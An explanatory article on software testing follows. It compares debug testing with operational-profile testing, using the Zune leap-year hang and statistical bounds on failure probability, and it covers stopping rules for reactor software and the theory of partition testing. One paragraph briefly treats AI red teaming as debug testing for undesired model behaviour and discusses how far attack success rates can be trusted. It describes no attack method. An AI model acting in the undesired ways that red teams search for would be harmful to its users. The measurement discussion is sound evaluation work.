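# Debug testing and operational-profile testing: which tests measure software reliability

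## Failures, operational profiles and the two aims of testing

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking what comes out. One aim is to find failures so that programmers can remove them. The other is to learn how reliable the program is, usually because someone has to decide whether to release it. Debug testing serves the first aim. The tester picks inputs that seem likely to make the program fail, or that exercise something no earlier test has touched. In operational testing, which serves the second aim, the tester draws inputs at random, with the frequencies expected in real use. Phyllis Frankl, Dick Hamlet, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini compared the two methods in *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability* (1997) and, at greater length, in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (1998). Most of the terms used below are theirs.

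### One program, two testers

On 31 December 2008 some models of the Zune, Microsoft's portable music player, froze until the next day. Princeton CITP's *Debugging the Zune Blackout* (2009) traces the freeze to a few lines of code that turn a count of days since the start of 1980 into a year. The routine starts at 1980. While the count is above 365, it subtracts the length of the current year and moves on to the next. In a leap year, however, it subtracts only if the count is above 366. On the last day of a leap year the count comes down to 366, so the loop neither stops nor subtracts anything, and it runs forever. This happens on day 10,593, which is 31 December 2008, but also on day 366, the last day of 1980.

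Suppose two people test this routine before the player ships. The first reads the code, notices the comparisons with 365 and 366, and tries 365, 366 and 367. The routine hangs on the second value. She can give the developers the failing input, and once they have repaired the loop, she can list the values she tried and confirm that the routine now handles them. But she can't tell from her results how much trouble the hang would have caused, because the failure rate of one in three depends on which values she chose to test.

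The second tester ignores the code and asks how owners will use the player. He assumes that it will be in service from the start of 2007 to the end of 2010 and will look up the date equally often on each of those 1,461 days. He then tests the routine on 1,000 days drawn at random from the period. The chance that 31 December 2008 comes up at least once is about one half. If it does, he finds the same hang as the first tester, with far more effort. Otherwise the player ships with the bug, and he reports 1,000 representative uses without a failure. That report is still useful evidence about what owners will experience. It suggests that failures are rare, which is correct on his assumptions, since the routine fails on only one date in 1,461. The next section uses probability theory to show how much a failure-free run of a given length proves.

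### The basic quantities

A *failure* is an execution whose output does not meet the specification. Frankl and colleagues treat the specification as a set of allowed input-output pairs. If the specification leaves out an input, the program may do anything on that input, even run forever, without failing.

An *oracle* is whatever a tester uses to decide whether an output is a failure. A stopwatch is nearly enough to detect a hang, but the tester needs a calendar to detect a wrong year. Oracles can be badly wrong. Marick, Bach and Kaner (2000), in *A Manager’s Guide to Evaluating Test Suites*, mention a set of 3,000 automated tests that reported success whatever the product did. Frankl and her co-authors assume a perfect oracle, one that detects every failure.

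The *operational profile*, written Q, is the probability distribution of inputs that the software meets in actual use. It gives each input t a probability Q(t), and these probabilities add up to 1. The *failure probability*, θ, is the chance that one input drawn from Q causes a failure:

θ = the sum of Q(t) over all failing inputs t

With the second tester's profile, θ is 1/1,461, or about 0.0007. Testers can't calculate θ this way for a large program, because they would need a list of every failing input, and if they had that list they could repair the program. They have to estimate θ instead. If successive inputs are independent draws from Q, the program's reliability over N uses, which is the probability that it completes all of them without a failure, is (1 − θ)^N. For 365 draws from the Zune profile, this is about 0.78.

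Code is deterministic, so a routine that hangs on day 10,593 hangs on it every time. Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987), in *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, locate the element of chance in the way people use software, which varies from user to user. θ can therefore change while the code stays the same. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, describes a case from his own work, the binary search routine in Java's standard library. To find the middle of an array, the routine added two positions and halved the sum. In an array of about a billion elements, the sum can exceed the largest number the variable holds, and the program crashes. The code was in the library for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Arrays of that size were inconceivable in the 1980s, when a well-known textbook printed the same method, but were common at Google by 2006.

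The value of θ also depends on what counts as one use. Dates come in order rather than at random, and every affected Zune in service reached 31 December 2008 on the same day. Frankl and her co-authors fit interactive programs into their model by treating a whole sequence of inputs, starting from a reset, as a single input. If a player's four years of service count as one input, θ for the date routine rises from 1/1,461 to 1. Both figures are correct, so a reliability figure means little unless its unit of use is stated. θ also does not measure harm, since a frozen player and a wrong year on the display count the same. Where the difference matters, Frankl and her co-authors suggest applying their analysis separately to each class of severity.

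Debug tests come from a source other than the operational profile. If a tester draws inputs from a distribution, that distribution is the *test profile*, V. If the first tester had picked one value at random from 365, 366 and 367, V would give each a probability of one third.

A *failure region* is a set of failing inputs that one change to the program removes. For a sensible repair of the Zune loop, the region contains the last day of every leap year. A region's *failure rate*, q, is the chance that one input from the operational profile falls in it, and its *detection rate*, d, is the chance that one debug test does. For this region, q is 1/1,461 and d is 1/3, which is 487 times as high. If a program's failure regions do not overlap, θ is the sum of their failure rates.

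*Delivered reliability* is the chance of failure-free use after programmers have fixed the failures that testing found. In the Zune case, either some test hits the region and the repair reduces θ to 0, or no test does and the player ships with θ at 1/1,461. With many regions of different sizes, delivered reliability depends on which ones the tests happen to reach.

### Why the authors avoid "fault"

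Programmers normally say that testing finds faults, or bugs, and that a program has some number of them. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, defines a fault in its standard glossary as the part of a program that causes a failure. Frankl and colleagues object that nobody can identify this part except as whatever the programmer changed to stop the failure, and that endlessly many other changes would also have stopped it.

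The difficulty arises even in the Zune routine, which is only a dozen lines long. One programmer might add an instruction to leave the loop when the count is 366 in a leap year. Another might rewrite the loop condition to compare the count with the length of the current year. A third might replace the loop with a calculation that uses four-year blocks of 1,461 days. All three repairs fix the failures on the same inputs but change different lines, so no single line was definitively "the fault".

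The number of faults also depends on the repair. A programmer could add a special case for day 10,593 only, and players would then get through 2008 but hang again on 31 December 2012. Counted this way, the routine had one fault for every leap year, rather than the single fault implied by the other three accounts. A partial repair could move the subtraction so that the routine returns the right year on 31 December but reports the day of the year as 0. Whether that input still fails depends on whether the specification also requires the day.

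Failures do not have this problem. Given a specification, an input either fails or does not, and one can say exactly which failing inputs a change removed. The authors therefore count a change as a fix only if it removes the failing inputs in question and adds no new ones. Cobb and Mills (1990) had already made much the same point in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, calling failures precise and errors imprecise. They observe that if a programmer changes five places in the code after a failure, the project's records will show five errors found and fixed.

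A failure region still depends on the change that defines it, as the hurried programmer's special case shows. To treat regions as properties of the program, Frankl and her co-authors have to assume that every tester who sees a given failure makes the same successful repair, and that regions do not overlap. They call the first assumption unrealistic in many situations of interest, especially for highly reliable programs, whose last failures may come from rare and complicated patterns of behaviour. People who speak of "faults" make the same assumption without stating it.

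### How testers choose inputs

Much debug testing works from a list of things to cover. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) surveys the main kinds. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement in the program at least once. Branch coverage requires them to take every decision both ways. On the Zune routine, a single test using day 1,000, which falls in September 1982, runs every statement and gives the right answer, so a tester could reach full statement coverage without seeing a failure. Full branch coverage also needs an input that makes the comparison with 366 false, and every such input hangs the routine, so a tester who covers every branch will see the failure.

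Other lists come from the specification. The tester writes down what the program should do and tries each item. For a date routine this would surely include leap years, although someone who thinks of 29 February may not think of 31 December. In mutation testing, the tester makes small changes to the program and checks whether the tests distinguish the changed versions from the original. Boundary testing focuses on values at the edge of a range, as the first Zune tester did. Stress testing uses extreme sizes or loads, such as a search through more than a billion elements, which would have exposed the crash Bloch describes.

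Frankl and her co-authors point out that testers use such lists in two ways. Some choose inputs by other means and then run a tool that reports which statements or branches they missed. Others pick an input for each item on the list. Either way, much is left to the tester's judgement, because an item such as "leap years" contains many inputs and only a few of them may fail.

Operational testing requires a profile, a way to sample from it, and an oracle fast enough to check a large number of tests, but no theory of where failures lie. The profile is the hardest of these to obtain. Frankl and colleagues concede that in many applications it is impractical to find a probability for every single input, and that even a crude approximation takes developers considerable effort. They also report that only a small minority of industrial organisations tested this way at the time.

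Operational testing is sometimes called random testing, though that term is broader. Zhu and colleagues call random testing representative when the distribution of inputs matches use, and nonrepresentative otherwise. The binary search shows how much the results of the two can differ. About half of the array lengths that a 32-bit integer can express lie in the range where the routine may crash. A tester drawing lengths uniformly could have hit the crash within a few tries, while a faithful sample of 1980s usage would never have triggered it. The uniform tester would have found a real failure but greatly overstated how often users met it.

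### Two questions, and the dispute behind them

The rest of the subject concerns which tests support an estimate of θ for the software as delivered, and which tests leave θ lower after programmers fix the faults they reveal. Frankl and her co-authors conclude that only operational testing gives a defensible estimate, but that either operational or debug testing may reduce θ more.

The two questions are easily confused because a long list of repaired failures feels like progress on both. Marick and colleagues separate them with an invented product that has five subsystems and 148 problems. One test team spends nearly all its time on the first subsystem and reports 100 problems there, leaving 12 in each of the others for customers to find. A second team spreads its effort and reports 74, half of the problems in each subsystem. The first team leaves the better product, with 48 problems remaining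 instead of 74, but it can tell the manager nothing about the other four subsystems. The second team can say which subsystem is shaky and which look sound. Marick and colleagues prefer the second team's approach, though Kaner, one of the co-authors, dissents in a footnote. He argues that a company that has already fixed its release date may want as many problems removed as possible, in which case the first team did the right thing. Even the second team has no estimate of θ, because its counts don't show how often users would meet each problem.

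Software engineers were arguing about this when the 1997 paper appeared. One side favored Cleanroom, a development method that Harlan Mills and colleagues had built at IBM. Cleanroom developers check their code by mathematical argument and never run it. A separate team then tests it on a sample of expected usage and certifies its mean time to failure. Cobb and Mills say that nobody should test program units separately. From IBM failure records, they estimate that usage testing is 20 times as cost-effective as coverage testing at finding execution failures. On the other side, Beizer (1997), in *Cleanroom process model*, agreed with much of Cleanroom but objected to its campaign against every form of testing except its own. He accused it of having "promoted dangerous malpractice" by attacking unit testing.

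The four authors had different research backgrounds. Frankl, at Polytechnic University in Brooklyn, had compared coverage methods by analysis and experiment. Hamlet, at Portland State University, had co-written a sceptical study of partition testing, which divides the inputs into classes and tests each class. Littlewood and Strigini, at City University's Centre for Software Reliability in London, had written on the limits of validating extremely reliable software. They judged that neither side had made its case. Case studies were few and hard to compare, and most theoretical comparisons had scored a method by its chance of finding at least one failure, which counts a trivial failure the same as a serious one. They scored methods by delivered reliability instead. They write that in most cases they had no idea what the results would be until they had done the analysis.

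Red teaming is a form of debug testing that deliberately searches for inputs that make an AI model behave in an undesired way. Its results are usually summarized as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or attacked goals that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of these rates often don't support conclusions about which system is safer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines how much a single red-team evaluation can show when the failures are rare.

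## Probability theory: which tests can estimate reliability

A tester who doesn't know which inputs fail can estimate θ by drawing inputs from Q and counting failures. Each draw fails with probability θ. If the draws are independent, their success probabilities multiply, so the probability of N failure-free uses is (1 − θ)^N.

### The failure share as an estimate

The obvious estimate of θ is the share of tests that fail. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals θ on average. If each test scores 1 when it fails and 0 when it succeeds, the expected score of one test is 1 × θ + 0 × (1 − θ) = θ. Expected values add up, so n tests have nθ expected failures, and the expected share is nθ/n = θ. The proof uses no information about the code, so the tester doesn't need to know the number or size of the failure regions.

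An unbiased estimate can still be poor if failures are rare. The share of n tests that fail has a standard deviation of √(θ(1 − θ)/n). With θ at 0.01, 10,000 tests produce about 100 failures, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the estimate is usually between 0.008 and 0.012. With θ at 0.0001, the same number of tests produces one failure on average and has a 37% chance of producing none.

### Two programs with the same test results

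If the tester draws inputs from a test profile V instead, the same proof shows that the share of tests that fail estimates the sum of V(t) over the failing inputs. This sum is the combined detection rate of the failing inputs, and Frankl and colleagues point out that it need not be related to θ.

The failure rate in debug tests can be very different from the failure rate in use. In an invented example, a program calculates the postage on parcels. A debug tester suspects certain unusual cases, so a tenth of her 1,000 tests use a parcel with zero weight and another tenth use a domestic parcel with two address labels. One version of the program gets the postage wrong for every zero-weight parcel and no others. Only one parcel in a million has zero weight in use. Another version gets the postage wrong for every parcel with two labels, and 30% of parcels in use have two because a large customer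 prints them that way. About 100 of her tests fail on either version.

The first version has a θ of 0.000001 and the second a θ of 0.3. Over ten uses, the first has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing at least once, and the second has a 97% chance. The observed detection rate of 0.1 is 100,000 times the first version's θ and a third of the second's. Running a million more debug tests would measure the detection rate very precisely but give no further information about θ.

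The tester can see which parcels failed and ask the postal company how common such parcels are, but that information comes from the operational profile, not her failure count. If she knows how likely each input was in her tests and how likely it is in use, she can weight the failures accordingly, as a later section explains. Debug tests that find no failures also lack this information. If a third version fails on every parcel over 20 kilograms and she happened to test none, she would see 1,000 successes whatever the share of such parcels in the post.

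### What the estimate depends on

Companies that have run a program for years often have records of millions of failure-free hours. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) write that many of these companies would like to calculate reliability by putting these numbers into a formula, but warn that this generally won't work. The formulas require that the inputs come from the right profile, the tests are independent, the oracle is sound and the program stays the same.

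Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the profile must be identical to that of future use, and that a similar one isn't enough. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, in which it no longer does its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The supplier's records contain no such episodes, since nobody regards maintenance as normal use. If a new customer's equipment happens to send that combination once in every thousand uses, θ for this customer is at least 0.001, however many failure-free hours the supplier has logged, even though the two profiles differ in only that one input. A later section discusses how much a tester can still conclude from a doubtful profile.

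The profile also has to include everything that affects the outcome, which may be more than the designers think. In *Guidelines for statistical testing*, the inputs include memory contents left by other programs, the load on the computer and even a faulty memory cell. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer was sure that it did not depend on GPS and had tried to rule out any dependence. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. A thousand tests drawn from a perfect profile of the *listed* inputs would have missed this dependence if GPS reception was good throughout.

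The same requirement applies to machine learning. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) note in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* that a classifier's usual accuracy score is this failure-share estimate, and that it is valid for actual use only if the test set is a sample of that use. Developers normally collect training data with balanced categories, regardless of how often each occurs in use.

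The failure share stays unbiased even when tests depend on one another, because expected values still add up, but dependence can make the estimate less precise. Suppose 1,000 tests consist of 100 batches of ten near-copies, and each batch either passes or fails as a whole. The tester then has only 100 pieces of evidence, so a margin of error calculated from 1,000 would be much too narrow.

Independence is hard to establish for programs with memory. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, considers an operating system with 100 million logged hours. Its behaviour at any moment depends on what has happened since it started, so the only plausible independent unit is a whole run from start-up to shutdown, including every input. No such run is likely to occur twice, and Ladkin sees no practical way to show that future runs will follow the same distribution.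 Software that returns to a fixed starting state after each use is far easier to assess. Some reactor protection systems work this way, monitoring the plant's instruments over a short period, acting if necessary and then resetting.

An imperfect oracle biases the estimate. If it catches a fraction c of the failures and never raises a false alarm, the observed share of failures estimates cθ instead of θ, and the tester has to divide by c. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, explain why c is often below 1 in long tests. People can inspect a few hundred results, but thousands or millions require an automatic check, which usually tests only some of the conditions a correct output must meet. False alarms also distort the estimate when failures are rare. If θ is 0.0001 and the oracle wrongly rejects one good output in a thousand,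 about ten of every eleven reported failures are false.

### A run without failures

Testers of critical software usually hope to see no failures at all. The estimate of θ is then 0, which nobody should take literally, so they calculate an upper bound instead. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − θ)^n. A large θ would make a long clean run very unlikely, and the 95% upper bound is the value of θ at which its probability falls to 5%:

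(1 − θ)^n = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the second Zune tester's 1,000 tests miss 31 December 2008, they all pass, and his bound is 0.003, or about one failure in 334 uses. That bound is correct, but it is more than four times the true failure rate of one in 1,461.

Solving the equation for n gives the number of clean tests needed to support a given claim:

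| Claim | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| θ below 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| θ below 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| θ below 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A program that only just meets its target, with θ exactly 0.001, will almost certainly fail such a test, because its chance of 2,995 successes in a row is 5%. Even a program ten times better than the target has only a 74% chance of passing, so a supplier who wants to be confident of passing must build something much better than the target.

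The 95% describes the test procedure. A program with θ above the bound would run this long without failing at most one time in twenty. The probability that this particular program's θ is below the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on how reliable the program was likely to be before testing.

Bayesian statistics includes this prior judgement explicitly. The assessor weights each possible value of θ by how likely she thinks it is, multiplies each weight by (1 − θ)^n after n clean tests, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) uses a uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability that θ exceeds p after n clean tests is then (1 − p)^(n+1), so 4,602 clean tests, one fewer than in the table, give a 99% probability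 that θ is below 0.001.

The two methods agree so closely because Littlewood and Wright use a uniform prior to represent a lack of information. This prior gives even odds that the program fails in more than half of its uses, which is implausible for a finished safety system. An assessor with a good record of similar programs could justify a different prior, which would give a different answer.

Unlike the upper bound, the Bayesian version also gives a direct forecast. With the uniform prior, the probability that the next m uses all succeed after n clean tests is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 4,602 clean tests, this probability is 99% for the next 46 uses, 82% for the next 1,000 and 50% for the next 4,603. Littlewood and Wright think this forecast is what an owner wants to know. They also warn against treating a 99% bound of 0.001 as if θ were 0.001, because the remaining 1% of probability could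 lie anywhere between 0.001 and 1.

### After a repair

Littlewood and Wright took up the subject because of a plan to test the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility had offered to show statistically that the software would fail in fewer than one in 1,000 emergencies, and it planned to run 5,000 realistic emergencies on a simulator. If the software failed in any of them, the regulator would insist on a repair. The question was whether the repaired software should then have to repeat the whole test.

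Starting the test over after a failure is less strict than it sounds, because it ignores the failure as well as the earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright point out that even an unrepaired system will eventually pass if the test is repeated enough times. If θ is 0.001, each attempt at 4,603 failure-free runs has about a 1% chance of success.

Their alternative assumes that the repair leaves θ unchanged. They update the uniform prior with all the successes and failures so far, then calculate how many more failure-free runs are needed to meet the requirement. If the first failure comes on run 1,000, the repaired software must pass another 5,635 runs, over a thousand more than in the original test. If it comes on run 4,602, just before the end, another 2,033 are enough. Under this assumption, restarting the original test after a repair would require too few runs after an early failure and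 more than necessary after a late one, because the earlier successes still count as evidence.

They then replace the bound on θ with a requirement that the predicted probability of the next 46 uses all succeeding be about 99%. Both need 4,602 runs if none fails, but the two requirements treat failures very differently.

| Failures so far | Total runs needed for the bound on θ | Total runs needed for the forecast |
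|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the forecast rule, each failure adds slightly more than one full test to the runs required. Even if the first failure comes on the last run, the repaired software must then pass 4,627 runs in a row. Littlewood and Wright prefer this rule for safety-critical systems.

Both rules are pessimistic in that they give no credit for the repair. Littlewood and Wright defend this by arguing that nobody knows how much the repaired region contributed to θ, and that the little evidence available suggests such contributions differ by several orders of magnitude. But the rules can also be too optimistic, because a bad repair can create new failing inputs and make the program worse, with no limit on how much worse. Littlewood and Wright concede that their model leaves this out. Bertolino and Strigini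 conclude more strictly that testing must start again after every change, because nobody can tell whether a particular repair has improved a particular program.

The count of clean tests should therefore restart after a repair, and an early failure is a reason to ask for a longer test than before. The bound rule is hard to defend after a late failure, because 2,033 clean tests are too little evidence about a program that the repair may have damaged. The forecast rule avoids this problem because its final series of clean tests is always long enough to support the original claim about the repaired program without the earlier tests.

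### The limit for ultra-high reliability

For continuously running software, engineers usually state a failure rate per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of surviving t hours is e^(−λt), and the 95% upper bound on λ after t failure-free hours is about 3/t. The best-known requirement in the field is that catastrophic failures in a civil airliner should occur less than once in 10^9 hours. Supporting that figure at 95% confidence takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need about 340 years.

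The requirement itself is reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with this failure rate would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. An airliner also has many critical systems that could fail.

Littlewood and Strigini then ask whether Bayesian reasoning can solve this problem. With a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, the probability of surviving another t hours after t0 hours without failure is t0/(t0 + t). The software therefore has a 50% chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. An assessor who wants a 50% chance of surviving a billion more hours must first observe a billion hours without failure.

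A more confident prior shortens the test, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on the prior. In one example, an assessor sees 1,000 hours without a failure and wants to conclude that the software has an even chance of lasting a million hours. One prior that leads to this conclusion gives the software a 45.8% chance of lasting that long before the test begins. The 1,000 hours raise the figure by about four percentage points.

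Such a prior would itself need strong evidence, such as the record of a development method. But if a method has met the requirement in all of n earlier projects, and the assessor has no other information, the expected probability that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For ten successes in ten projects, that is about 92%. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that any method has a well-documented record of this kind.

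Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined reliability growth models as another possible shortcut. These models use the intervals between past failures to predict how a program will behave after its latest repair. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an experiment with six programs. In the first program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six versions. Assuming it would keep falling at the same pace, they calculated that the program would need 23 repairs to reach a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs a second, the failure leading to the last repair would take about 340,000 years to appear.

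Butler and Finelli allow an exception for software that runs rarely in service but quickly in a test. Because the number of uses matters, testing can establish a very low failure rate per hour for such software. If a test takes a tenth of a second, software that receives one input a month could meet the same requirement with an expected 16 days of testing. A flight control system gains nothing from this because it receives ten or more inputs a second. They add that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone must also check the answers.

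The limit applies to what testers can demonstrate, and the software may be more reliable than that. Frankl and her co-authors argue that only debug testing has some hope of improving a program this reliable, because operational tests will almost never reach its remaining failures, but they say debug testing can't demonstrate the improvement. Some regulators respond by relying less on software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can support a claim of that rate with 46,050 failure-free tests, and other safety systems have to provide the rest of the required reliability.

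### Can clean debug tests count?

The best argument for counting debug tests as evidence of reliability is that they may help show that a program has no failing inputs. Hamlet had suggested estimating the probability of this, and he, Voas and others developed the idea in the early 1990s. Their approach depends on what they called *testability*, the probability that a test fails, given that the program has at least one failing input.

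Suppose the tester knows that this probability is at least h. A program with failing inputs would then pass T independent tests with a probability of at most (1 − h)^T. If the program passes all T tests, the tester claims a confidence of 1 − (1 − h)^T that it is perfect. If h is 0.01, 299 passing tests give 95% confidence. The same number of passing operational tests would support only the claim that θ is below 0.01.

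The gain comes from the extra knowledge in h, and the argument has two advantages. First, the tests need not follow the operational profile, since a perfect program has a θ of 0 under any profile. The tester can therefore choose the inputs most likely to expose failures. Second, a perfect program never fails, however long it runs. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of a program that runs 20 times a second for ten years, or about 6 billion times. A θ of less than about 1.6 × 10^-12 would give it a 99% chance of no failures in that period, and so would a 99% probability that it is perfect.

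Bertolino and Strigini accept the basic idea but object to the confidence figure. They imagine 10,000 programs, of which 200 are perfect, and a test that imperfect programs pass 5% of the time. All 200 perfect programs pass, but so do about 490 of the other 9,800. A program that has passed therefore has a 200 in 690 chance of being perfect, or 29%, although the "confidence" is 95%. If P is the probability of perfection before testing, the correct figure afterwards is

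P / (P + (1 − h)^T × (1 − P))

People often mistake confidence for the probability that a claim is true. Even Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95% confidence as a better than 19 in 20 chance that a claim is true. That is nearly correct for a bound on θ with a uniform prior, but it can be badly wrong for a claim that a program is perfect, because few large programs are perfect to begin with. Bertolino and Strigini also compare a program written by notoriously incompetent developers with one written by the best company in the field. If both passed the same tests without failure, they would have the same confidence figure, but no sensible buyer would trust them equally.

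They also reject the advice, given by some supporters of testability, to design programs that fail more readily when they are faulty. If testers use the operational profile and a perfect oracle, the θ of a program with failing inputs equals its testability, so a faulty program that passes the tests is more dangerous if its testability is high. For a 10% prior chance of perfection and 1,000 tests without a failure, Bertolino and Strigini's formula gives an expected θ of about 0.00009 if testability is 0.0001, and 0.0011 if it is 0.002. The expected θ falls again when testability is much higher, to about 0.000004 at 0.01, because almost no faulty program would then pass.

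A safer approach is to improve the oracle. An oracle that examines the program's internal data as well as its output can detect errors that would not have led to a failure, so testing reveals more errors without making the program worse in use. Built-in checks can do this, and so can running several versions of a program and comparing their results.

Finding h is the harder problem. One method is to insert artificial errors into the code and see how often the tests expose them. Bertolino and Strigini think this may work for small procedures, where simple changes resemble real mistakes. In large, mature systems, many failures come from subtle mismatches between components, or from one component overwriting another's data, and nobody knows how to imitate these in realistic proportions. Anyone who wants to rely on a red-team exercise that found nothing also has to estimate how likely it was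 to find a flaw if one existed.

Debugging makes the estimate even harder. Testers tend to remove the most easily detected failure regions first. The same tests are less likely to find the remaining regions, so a value of h measured on the early failures is too high for the later ones. Bertolino and Strigini conclude that there is no trustworthy way to measure testability for extremely reliable programs, where assessors would benefit most from measuring it.

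## Mathematical models: which tests leave a repaired program more reliable

Software teams usually repair the failures they find, so they also want to know which tests will leave θ lowest after the repairs. Researchers first spent about ten years on the simpler question of which tests are most likely to find at least one failure.

### Random testing against partition testing

In separate books from the late 1970s, Myers called random testing probably the poorest way to choose test cases, while Thayer and colleagues recommended it for the final test of a program (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001, *Proportional sampling strategy*). Duran and Ntafos took up the disagreement in 1984 by simulating random testing and partition testing on imaginary programs.

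Suppose a partition tester divides the inputs into K classes. If a share θi of the inputs in class i fail and the tester runs ni tests there, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − θ1)^n1 × (1 − θ2)^n2 × … × (1 − θK)^nK

The probability of at least one failure in n tests drawn at random from all the inputs is 1 − (1 − θ)^n, where θ is the average of the class failure rates, weighted by how often a random input falls in each class.

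Duran and Ntafos simulated programs whose inputs were divided into 25 or 50 classes, and ran one test per class. Each class had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all its inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of them. Partition testing did about as well as random testing, although these failure rates should have suited it because it works best when the inputs in a class all fail or all succeed. Hamlet and Taylor repeated the simulation in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990). In one run with the same settings, partition testing had a 68% chance of finding a failure and random testing 58%. Running 32 random tests instead of 25 could close a gap of this size.

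Hamlet and Taylor's simplest model helps explain the result. Suppose a random input is equally likely to fall in any of K classes, and all the failing inputs are in one class. If the program's overall failure rate is θ, that class fails at a rate of Kθ, so partition testing with one test per class has a chance of Kθ of finding a failure. K random tests have a chance of 1 − (1 − θ)^K, which is almost the same when Kθ is small. With 1,000 classes and a θ of 0.00001, both methods have a chance of about 1%. The gap is largest when Kθ is 1. With 1,000 classes, that happens when θ is 0.001, and partition testing is then certain to find a failure, while random testing still has a 63% chance.

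Hamlet and Taylor then looked for conditions that would help partition testing more. Making the classes more uniform had little effect. Arranging for random inputs to seldom reach the classes with high failure rates helped more, and raised partition testing's lead to 71% against 48%. They concluded that dividing up the inputs helps if the tester already suspects where the failures are and runs extra tests there. They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on routines that the least experienced programmer wrote, that someone changed late in the design, or that make a designer uneasy. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998), from Bell Labs, concludes that some earlier claims about the inefficiency of partition testing were wrong.

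Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, replaced the simulations with a formal analysis and showed that partition testing can be better or worse than random testing. The postage program from the previous section illustrates both cases. Suppose a tester divides parcels into one domestic class, which makes up 90% of the post, and nine foreign zones, which share the rest equally. She runs one test in each of the ten classes. If the program fails on every parcel to one of the zones, she is certain to find the failure, while ten random tests have an 11% chance of finding it. But if it fails on a tenth of domestic parcels, her chance is only 10%, while random testing has a 61% chance.

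She can avoid the bad case by making the number of tests in each class proportional to the size of the class. Chen and Yu (1994) proved in *On the relationship between partition and random testing* that partition testing is then at least as likely as random testing to find a failure. With 90 tests, for example, she would use 81 domestic parcels and one parcel for each zone.

The proof is short. Let pi be the share of inputs in class i, and let ni = n × pi. The chance that all the partition tests pass is then the nth power of

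(1 − θ1)^p1 × (1 − θ2)^p2 × … × (1 − θK)^pK

and the chance that all n random tests pass is the nth power of

p1(1 − θ1) + p2(1 − θ2) + … + pK(1 − θK)

The product is a weighted geometric mean of the classes' success rates, and the sum is their arithmetic mean with the same weights. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so the partition tests are never more likely to miss every failure.

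Chen and Yu later showed that no other allocation has this guarantee for every program. The gains are modest. On published programs with artificial errors, a version with equal-sized classes and one test in each was about 7.5% more effective than random testing on average, and 27% more effective at best. Ntafos objected in 1998 that exact proportions can require very many tests. Chen and colleagues replied that testers can round the numbers, and that the method is recommended only for people who have no idea where the failures are.

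### Why the chance of finding a failure is the wrong score

Frankl and colleagues accept this score only for someone who wants to stop testing when the tests find nothing, since that person should use the tests most likely to find something. The score is inadequate for a team that repairs what it finds, because it doesn't reflect how often users will meet a failure and doesn't count any failure after the first.

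The work on proportional sampling is even further from reliability in use, because it measures the size of a class by the number of inputs in it. Chen and colleagues chose this measure deliberately. They point out that developers often don't know the operational profile, and they want a method that doesn't favor one fault over another. But a team that cares about delivered reliability wants to favor the failures that users will meet most often.

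### Expected θ after repairs

The 1998 model by Frankl and colleagues starts from a program with known failure regions and predicts θ after T tests and the resulting repairs. It assumes, as before, that the regions are separate, the oracle is perfect, and each repair removes a whole region without breaking anything else.

Consider a region with failure rate q and detection rate d. One debug test misses it with probability 1 − d, so T independent debug tests all miss it with probability (1 − d)^T. The region contributes q to θ if it survives and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is q(1 − d)^T. Adding up the regions gives

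expected θ after T debug tests = the sum of q(1 − d)^T over all regions

An operational test hits a region with probability q, so

expected θ after T operational tests = the sum of q(1 − q)^T over all regions

If the program has only one region, debug testing is better when d is greater than q. For the Zune routine, where d is 1/3 and q is 1/1,461, one debug test leaves the region in place with probability 2/3. It would take 592 operational tests to do as well.

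The two kinds of test may not cost the same. If a budget pays for either TD debug tests or TR operational tests, debug testing is better when (1 − d)^TD is less than (1 − q)^TR. For small d and q this is approximately

d × TD > q × TR

A debug test can therefore take up to d/q times as much effort as an operational test and still be worth using. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* examines a related limit for automated tools, which is how much analysis a systematic method can do before plain random testing becomes more efficient.

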